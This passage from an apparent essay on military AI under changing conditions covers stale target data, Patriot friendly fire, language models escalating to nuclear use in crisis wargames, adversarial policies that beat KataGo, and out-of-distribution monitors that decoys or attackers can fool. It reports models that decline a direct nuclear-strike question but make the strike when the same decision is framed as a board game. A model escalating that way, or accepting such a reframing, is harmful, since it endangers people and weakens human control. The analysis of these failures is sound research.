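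Still, it is more useful to treat stale data as a separate fault. No model had learned anything false, and a card index would have failed in the same way. Retraining Maven on pictures of the war wouldn't have corrected the entry, but an analyst with access to the right database could have corrected it in a minute. The war didn't make the entry wrong either. It had been wrong for years, and the error became deadly only when someone acted on it. In Gaza, by contrast, the war changed where people lived and whose phone they carried.

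An outdated database can also produce a faulty model. If developers trained an image model on satellite pictures with labels from the same old database, a 2019 picture of the Minab site would be labelled "naval facility" even though it shows a football pitch. With enough such entries, the model would learn to associate playgrounds with the navy. It would then make the same mistake at schools that had never been on any list, and a test that used labels from the same database would count those answers as correct.

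### Changes since the strike

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and is using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. Such a check would probably have worked at Minab. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

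The check would work less well for shelters that nobody has mapped, such as a warehouse where a family has been living since last week. An enemy who learned of the check could also add false schools to a public map. Neither problem is a reason to do without it, because when two sources conflict, someone should look at a fresh image, and a false school would take up some of the analysts' time.

The military has been slow to examine its error. After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages. Cohen reports that the first two took less than a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation had replaced it. CNN's sources also said that, while the strikes continued, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers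 to know what investigators had learned in interviews. If so, the people choosing new targets had little chance to learn from the mistake.

### Friendly aircraft and air defence

An air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether an object on radar is an enemy missile or a friendly jet. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet soon afterwards and killed the pilot. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), which summarises the inquiries, reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked training and a necessary piece of equipment.

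Software also contributed. Britain's official inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad, to cover the many models worldwide, and nobody had narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was likely to have.

Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules, so it had no training data in the usual sense, but its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it, which would make sense under such an attack. In Iraq there were nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. This closely resembles label shift, because aircraft were far more common, relative to missiles, than the design assumed.

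The board estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile. Even an error rate of one in a million would therefore have produced a few false alarms, compared with only nine real missiles.

The cause of the most recent case is still unclear. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Nobody died, and both governments acknowledged friendly fire, but by 5 March neither had explained how it happened. New Lines Magazine reported that most observers suspected a Patriot, while the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The magazine found a Patriot error puzzling because Patriots in the Gulf mainly watch for ballistic missiles, which look very different from an F-15 on radar.

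Losing three jets in one incident suggests a common cause. If the mistakes were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. The cause could be a fault in the Patriot's software, a missing identification code or one pilot's false belief about whose jets they were. Nothing the magazine reports shows that AI was involved, though it presents the losses as a warning about AI.

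## How do models that advise on strategy behave in a crisis?

Target databases describe what is on the ground, but commanders and governments also have to decide how to respond and guess what the other side will do next. Software increasingly advises them on both. Claude, the language model that summarised documents inside Maven, will also recommend a course of action if asked.

Models have much less to learn from in strategy than in recognition. Shaya's radar network had 3,671 training images of ten vehicles. Serious confrontations between nuclear powers are few, and none has led to nuclear use. If there had been 20, each with a 14% risk of nuclear use, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none led to it, so we can't tell from the record whether the risk is tiny or alarming. Similarly, Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against nuclear weapons may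 look strong only because the crises that might have broken it ended in time.

The outcomes are also hard to label. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba after the United States imposed a naval blockade, promised not to invade, and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Nobody can rerun the crisis to find out whether firmness or concessions worked. An opponent also adapts, unlike a truck that a classifier labels. A government that expects a certain move prepares for it, so a strategy that worked once may fail the next time because the opponent has learned to expect it.

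### Forecasting wars that have not started

ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts deaths from armed conflict for small squares on a map. Unlike most strategic advice, its forecasts can be scored against what happened.

Such systems do best where fighting is already under way. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 districts, 30 are at war. Over the next year, 27 of those wars continue and ten new ones start. A forecast that repeats last year's map is right about 27 of the 30 districts it marks as at war and finds 73% of the districts that see fighting (27 of 37), but it predicts none of the new wars. Predicting those means picking out ten districts from 970 peaceful ones, many of which have been poor and badly governed for decades without a war. A model that flagged the 97 peaceful districts it rated most at risk and caught five of the ten new wars would be doing well, but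 about 95% of its warnings would still be false.

*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only the places and times of past violence. Over a 36-month forecast, it did better than a ViEWS model that also used social and geographic data. Only the best ViEWS combination of models beat it, by a small margin. Past violence therefore supplies most of the predictive power, and such a model has little data from which to predict violence in a place that has had none recently.

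The history-only model has a 0.93 chance of rating a randomly chosen violent square as riskier than a randomly chosen peaceful one, but its average precision, which false alarms pull down, is 0.27. The scores can differ this much because violence is rare. If one square in 100 is violent and it outranks 93% of the peaceful ones, about seven peaceful squares still rank above it, so only one of the top eight is violent. Both scores combine new and continuing wars, so the model could be much worse at predicting new wars than either score suggests.

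*The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows a ViEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 that looks like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival method that matches patterns in space and time predicted eight such squares. This single example was chosen to present the rival method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

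### Language models as national leaders

Language models have been trained on far more writing about war than any statistical forecasting model, including histories, memoirs and decades of nuclear theory. Researchers have mostly studied their strategic behaviour by having them play leaders in invented crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were difficult to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China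 that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Payne adds that the models failed to reflect differences between opponents.

Those models are now several generations old. Payne, of King's College London, used newer ones in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, with both sides moving at once. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

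Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, in which it filled both seats, so it occupied 14 seats. The percentages below are shares of those seats. The wins exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
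|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

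*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes how these results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. But no people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether human players would have been more restrained under the same rules.

### Training, prompts or rules?

The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game. If one side mobilised its army and the other offered a small concession, the side that conceded lost territory. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring rule makes it less puzzling, because a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the leaders could trade one set of missiles for another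 without either side having to win.

Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war resulted from another rule, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. At 10%, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident, and accidents did occur in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself, but it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those two games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games ended at once, so the model could not explain or correct what had happened.

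The rules can't explain why the models behaved differently, because they were the same for all three. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back and lost every time to the other models. When it played itself in one of these games, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Differences in training probably explain the contrast. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint when human raters rewarded harmless answers, and that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons influenced all three models, but he had no access to the training data or methods.

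The instructions mattered too. Payne modelled the two leaders loosely on the early Cold War, and the briefing for one of them described an unpredictable man with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini then wrote about its unpredictability as a strategic asset. In one scenario, the rising power was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude quoted the line as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the leader profiles don't fully explain the behaviour, but the scenario text may still have had an effect. GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in open-ended games, but went beyond strategic nuclear threats in games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline alone may not have caused the change.

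Calling the task a game can change what a model will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. In that game, launching was always the winning move and the victim couldn't retaliate, so a launch partly showed that the model understood the rules.

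### The same model in a different test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a format without territory or an opponent. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

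Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though threats were much more common. GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's games, and it used nuclear weapons in all eight of its Payne games with a deadline. Some of the difference arises because the test's rate is per answer and Payne's is per game, and a small risk per turn adds up. But even at 2% per turn, nuclear use would occur in only about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length with a deadline. The set-up around the model must account for much of the gap.

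The answers also depended on the country. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Sentences about an existential threat and a possible strategic strike had a smaller effect. They raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

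Asking the same question again could also change the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

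A small test of newer models found a much larger effect of nationality. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Opus 5.5, from the same company, didn't show this pattern. With 32 runs, a difference this large isn't chance, but it comes from one scenario on a personal blog. The many studies that use invented countries may miss this kind of bias, because a model that seems even-handed between Alpha and Beta may treat Iran and Israel very differently.

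The experiments show that training, prompts and rules all affect escalation, but not how much each contributes. League and Dawson ran their own game with AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers, and they also call the source of escalation unknown in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Some of the escalation seems easy to control. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two simple interventions in the Rivera set-up, though with only one small model.

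Matlin (2026), in *Position*, identifies the referee as another source of escalation. In an open-ended wargame, a language model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. If the model tends to describe crises as getting worse, the players will face a worsening crisis whatever they do. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military planning or policy without an auditable case that they are safe, but that they are useful for finding faults in models.

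### How similar are the models to people?

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with groups of graduate students who had played four crisis simulations at American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Six models received the same briefings and lists of actions as the students.

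In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from picking at random among the three to six options in each decision. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, where the players were rivals.

The comparison is limited because the second round included only 45 decisions, the students weren't experienced leaders, and nobody measured how often two groups of students would agree with each other. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so the disagreement isn't simply due to models being more aggressive than people. The models mostly justified their actions by appealing to stability and cooperation. They seldom reasoned about how to outwit an adversary, whereas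 Payne's models, which were prompted to do so, did it constantly.

Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that imitating people more closely would be enough, because individuals are too strange for a model of typical decision-making to capture. This limitation matters most in a crisis, where the outcome may depend on one unusual leader.

None of these experiments comes close to predicting the advice a model would give in a real emergency. A government's system would have access to secret documents, its own instructions and an official who could argue with it. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each set-up separately. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence those people by determining which options they read about first.

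### Five models and the war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 allowed a more realistic test. It started after current models' training data ended, so they couldn't remember the outcome. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each, they gave five models only news published before it, up to about 120,000 tokens (pieces of words), and asked them to estimate the probabilities of what would happen next.

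Li and colleagues scored answers to 42 questions that later events could settle. They scored each answer by how close it was to the truth, so a forecast of 80% for something that happened scores 0.8. Always answering 50% would score 0.50.

| Topic | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas and shipping | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of attack | 0.67 |
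| Leadership and political signals | 0.67 |

The models did best on questions where one event leads to another through prices and supply. For example, if Qatar stops producing gas, buyers in Asia and Europe will compete for what is left. This happens in war as well as in peace. The models did worse when the answer depended on what a government would choose to do. Their lowest average score, 0.55, came on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved and the models expected the war to spread further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 on that set of questions, well below what it would have got by answering 50% every time.

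The overall average of 0.72 is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring method rewards exaggeration. If 70% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers 70% every time averages 0.58, while one who answers 100% every time averages 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores. They also chose the 11 moments in hindsight, with help from people who had lived through them, so the questions concern developments that turned out to matter, whereas a real adviser would have had to work out what to ask. No human forecasters answered the same questions for comparison.

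The written answers are more informative than the scores. On the eve of the war, the models identified the American build-up as a strong pressure to attack. When asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude still judged that the build-up had gone too far for either. An official could therefore have got a different impression from the same model, with the same news, by asking about diplomacy instead of war.

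Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. Once the fighting spread, their forecasts changed, and by 6 March they were predicting a messy ceasefire after weeks of attrition. American forces went on striking targets for more than five weeks. The revision was sensible, but a government deciding whether to start the war would have needed the early forecast to be right.

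The war's events were new to the models, but this type of war was familiar because their training text includes decades of writing about Iran, oil shocks and American air campaigns. A conflict between countries with little written history would be a harder test.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

Military planners ask narrower questions than heads of government do, such as which aircraft should attack a target and with what weapon. The US Air Force tested software for answering such questions in the summer of 2025, in a Las Vegas experiment called DASH-2. Six companies and one Air Force team watched human crews at work, built tools in two weeks and then competed alongside operators against crews without AI.

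The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per minute. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said not all of the software's plans were viable. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon although the weather was cloudy. Cloud can block the heat that such a weapon's sensor detects.

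An error like that would never appear in a test on clear days. The plan looks sensible, and a reviewer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to spot the error. Checking uses up some of the time that the software saves. If a reviewer spends more than 96 seconds on each of the ten plans, the review takes longer than the 16 minutes the staff needed to write three.

The Air Force has given a figure for speed but hasn't said how many of the AI plans were flawed, or how many of the human ones were. In the first round, DASH-1, it reported a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. The general blamed the errors in the second round on the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account. A third round was under way in September 2025, with many of the same companies, and the Air Force planned another for early 2026.

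It is easy to add weather to the software once someone notices that it is missing, but harder to account for factors that nobody lists because they have never mattered before. In *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McKinsey consultant David Ware says that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. A planning model trained on campaigns in which American aircraft controlled the sky might send tanker aircraft where an enemy with long-range missiles could shoot them down.

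### How superhuman Go programs lost

The board game Go has none of the problems that make strategy hard to learn from history. Every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The best programs have been far stronger than any human professional for years, but researchers found a way to beat one of them, KataGo, almost every time.

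Researchers trained a second program solely to defeat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Ordinary amateurs could beat this second program, but it learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. Surrounded stones can be captured in Go, and a competent human would see the threat coming. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the technique and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

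KataGo had become strong by playing copies of itself. Strong players rarely create such rings, so these positions, though legal, were almost absent from its training data. KataGo's developers added games of this type to its training, and the program learned to defend against the original attack. Researchers then trained new attackers against the improved version and found variations that still beat it most of the time.

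A rating against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a determined opponent can do. The weakness resembles that of the truck classifier that misses one arrangement of tarpaulin in a thousand, except that the opponent needs a whole sequence of moves to reach it. Something similar happened in Payne's games without any special training. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had identified a mismatch between GPT-5.2's words and actions, but forecast a conventional attack.

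KataGo's attackers had a copy of the model they targeted, as most designers of adversarial camouflage do, but an army would rarely have a copy of its enemy's model. If a government takes advice from a language model that anyone can buy, however, its opponents can give the same model the same crisis thousands of times and look for moves it handles badly. These tests would be less exact without the government's own instructions and secret documents, but they might still be useful.

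## Can a model tell that it has left its training conditions?

KataGo rated its position as winning while its opponent surrounded its stones, and the Air Force's missile finder was 90% confident in answers that were mostly wrong, so confidence gave no warning in either case. Engineers can add a separate check, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold. They rarely have samples of the unfamiliar inputs the model will later receive, so they usually set the threshold on ordinary data, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of familiar images.

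### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, where a low value marks the input as unfamiliar. This score would probably miss the second section's example of a tank seen from above, because the hypothetical network classified the tank as a truck with 90% confidence.

The *energy score* uses the raw class scores, s₁, s₂ and so on, before softmax turns them into percentages:

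energy = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on pictures of plant disease, explains that the energy keeps the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. Higher energy means a less familiar input. The tank seen from the side had raw scores of 6 and 2, which give an energy of −6.0. Seen from above, it had scores of 1 and 3.2, which give −3.3, so a threshold of −5 would flag the view from above. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a classifier was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about an unfamiliar one, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

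Distance methods use a network's *features*, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from an image. The Mahalanobis distance compares the new features, z, with the average features of a class, μ:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much the training features vary. The monitor uses the distance to the closest class. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's spread, squares the result and adds the squares. A difference of 2 adds 4 to the total if the spread is 1 but only 0.25 if it is 4. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest training image.

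Developers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. If one copy gives "tank" 95% and another gives "truck" 95%, the disagreement is 0.49. If both give each class 50%, the disagreement is zero, because both predictions show the same ambiguity. It is also zero if both give 95% to the same wrong answer, which can easily happen when they were trained on the same pictures.

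### Why confidence stays high

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, was greater for a random dog than for a random image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

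More training data doesn't solve this problem. As the data grows, copies of a network tend to converge on the same answers, even about things they have never seen. Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its examples resemble what later turns up. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice.

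*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a mathematical reason for overconfidence in a very common type of network. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Far enough out in almost any direction, there are no more boundaries to cross, so the class scores continue in straight lines and the gap between them keeps growing. If the gap between two classes at distance a is 0.2a − 1, confidence is 73% at a distance of 10, 95% at 20 and 99.99% at 50. The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but it shows that confidence doesn't necessarily fall as inputs become less like the training data.

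### Near and far

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training images. For a network trained on pictures of tanks, a new model of tank is harder to detect as unfamiliar than a carpet. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference for many detectors on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the percentage chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. ASH is a detector that simplifies the network's internal signals before scoring them.

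| Score | Near (hard) | Far (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76 | 85 |
| Energy | 76 | 89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55 | 74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71 | 90 |
| ASH | 78 | 96 |

The columns differ partly because the researchers sorted the image sets by how hard they were for detectors. The near column is still the better guide to how detectors would perform in war, where most new things are variations on old ones. Energy does no better than the plain class probability in that column.

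Li, Lu and colleagues more recently tested 14 networks with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images, which gives a result closer to what an operator would experience. On average, class probability, energy and similar scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. Larger networks did better, but progress on the hard cases was very slow.

Detectors also flag familiar objects that merely look different. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues added corrupted and stylised pictures of the known objects to the familiar set, most methods lost more than 10 points on the near images, and detection based on the highest class probability fell from 76 to 61. A monitor that flags every dusty truck wastes people's time if the classifier can still recognise the trucks. In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider existing methods and benchmarks poorly suited to satellite and aerial pictures,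 partly because data is scarce and scenes contain objects at many scales.

### Unfamiliar but correct

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy and Air Force tested a nearest-neighbour monitor on radar images of military vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy artificial noise, and set the monitor's threshold to flag about 1% of such images. The ranges in the table cover four networks.

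| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photos of small objects, or random noise | 100% | – |

The monitor flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks classified the simulated ones more accurately. On the 30° images, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, though this set had only 114 images of two vehicles. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity can't be used as a proxy for error. The flags were still somewhat informative. On real images at similar angles, the networks mislabeled 22–48% of flagged images and 8–24% of unflagged ones.

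### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time.

Developers set aside n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. They give each one an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 examples, that is the 90th score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set of possible answers for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. An image with 60% for "tank", 35% for "truck" and 5% for "bus" gets the set "tank or truck".

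The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but it requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new example's number is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument fails if the new image comes from a different source. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability "all too common".

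Even label shift is enough to break the guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the average over all classes, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 91% of civilian trucks and 41% of military ones, the average is the intended 90% when 2% of trucks are military. In the build-up from the first section, where 40% are military, the average falls to 71%, even though each kind of truck looks the same as before.

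*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how the COVID-19 pandemic affected conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Lee trained models on supply-chain records from before February 2020 for eight tasks, including predicting payment terms. The cutoffs for including an answer in a set were based on records from the first months of the pandemic, and the models were tested on later records. The share of sets containing the right answer ranged from 99.9% in one task down to 22%, 14% and 12% in the three worst. In those three tasks the sets also became smaller, so the predictions looked more precise even though they were wrong more often.

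An adaptive version widens the sets after they miss the right answer. In the three worst tasks, this raised the share of sets that contained the right answer by 48 to 72 percentage points. But in a task with 459 possible answers, the sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of them, too many to be useful to anyone who has to choose. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction, which a company that ships goods can supply but a drone crew often can't.

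### What can an operator do with 500 flags?

Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 detections a day, and a monitor attached to it catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. That is much better than the class-probability and energy scores performed in the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues.

| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar detections | 50 | 600 |
| Flags | 88 | 500 |
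| Flags that are right | 40 | 480 |
| Unfamiliar detections missed | 10 | 120 |
| Unfamiliar share of unflagged detections | 1% | 24% |

In peacetime, more than half the flags are false alarms, so operators learn to dismiss them. But at three minutes each, one person can check all 88 flags in about four and a half hours. The unflagged detections are almost all familiar, so leaving them unchecked is reasonable.

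In war, 96% of the flags are correct, and checking them takes 25 hours of work a day, or at least four people on eight-hour shifts. As with Waymo's remote assistants, demand for human help jumps when people are busiest. A higher threshold would cut flags but miss more than 120 unfamiliar inputs. Those misses are a more serious problem than the workload because the operator gets no warning of them. About one in four unflagged detections is now of an unfamiliar object, even though operators may have learned that unflagged detections are safe to use.

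The war column is probably too optimistic, since it assumes the monitor works as well as before. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as more kinds of unknown target appear, and eventually stops filtering them out.

The total number of flags may be the most useful figure for the operator. If it jumps from 88 to 500, the operator can tell without checking any of them that conditions have changed.

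### Noticing that the whole stream has changed

A somersaulting Marine is a single odd input among ordinary ones. In the military build-up, each truck looks normal and only the proportions have changed, so a monitor that scores images one by one may have nothing to flag. Detecting that kind of change requires comparing batches of images.

One way to detect a change in conditions is the *classifier two-sample test*. Engineers mix 1,000 old images with 1,000 new ones, train a classifier on half of the mixture to tell old from new, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier will do no better than guessing and get about 500 of the 1,000 test images right. It would get 550 or more right by luck less than once in 1,000 tests, so a score that high is strong evidence of a shift. Nobody has to label what the images show, because their dates serve as labels.

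The test is slow, however, because collecting the new images takes a full day at 1,000 detections a day. With only 100 test images, a score of 55% or better would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Hodge and colleagues describe a method for data that arrives in sequence. It makes predictions on overlapping windows of the data and combines the results into one statistical test. Shorter windows give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

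A positive result also doesn't show how much harm to expect. Lee ran this test and two others on the eight supply-chain tasks. All three detected a shift in every task, including the one where conformal prediction lost 0.1 percentage points and the one where it lost 77. How heavily a model relied on its single most important input predicted the harm much better, though mainly for one family of models based on decision trees. Comparing inputs also can't detect a change in the right answers if the inputs stay the same, as with the car out at two in the morning under a curfew.

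### A decoy built to look familiar

All these methods measure how far an input is from the training data, and a decoy's builder tries to make that distance small. If the training pictures show clean tanks, a new inflatable tank may be closer to them than a real one with mud on its sides and a cage welded to its turret. The monitor would then flag the real tank and pass the inflatable one. Lowering the threshold would flag more real tanks before it caught the decoy.

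A better novelty detector wouldn't catch a convincing decoy, because the image resembles the training data and only the correct label has changed. Catching it takes evidence that its builder didn't imitate, such as engine heat, tracks in the soil or movement over several days. Russia's foam decoy drones, for example, return a strong radar echo, but a camera at close range could distinguish one from a Shahed.

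An opponent can also attack the monitor itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite work showing that existing OOD detectors are easy to defeat. The opponent could make a dangerous object look familiar to the detector, or scatter strange but harmless objects until the analysts can't keep up with the flags.

### After the flag

The system can abstain, which means giving no answer. In the radar experiment, if the least accurate of the four networks had abstained on every real image at similar angles that the monitor flagged, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 76% on the remaining images. It would have left 406 of 1,345 images unanswered, about half of which it had classified correctly. On a damage map, abstaining leaves some buildings unlabelled for someone to check later. It is less useful to an air-defence crew with seconds to decide, because giving no answer may let a missile through.

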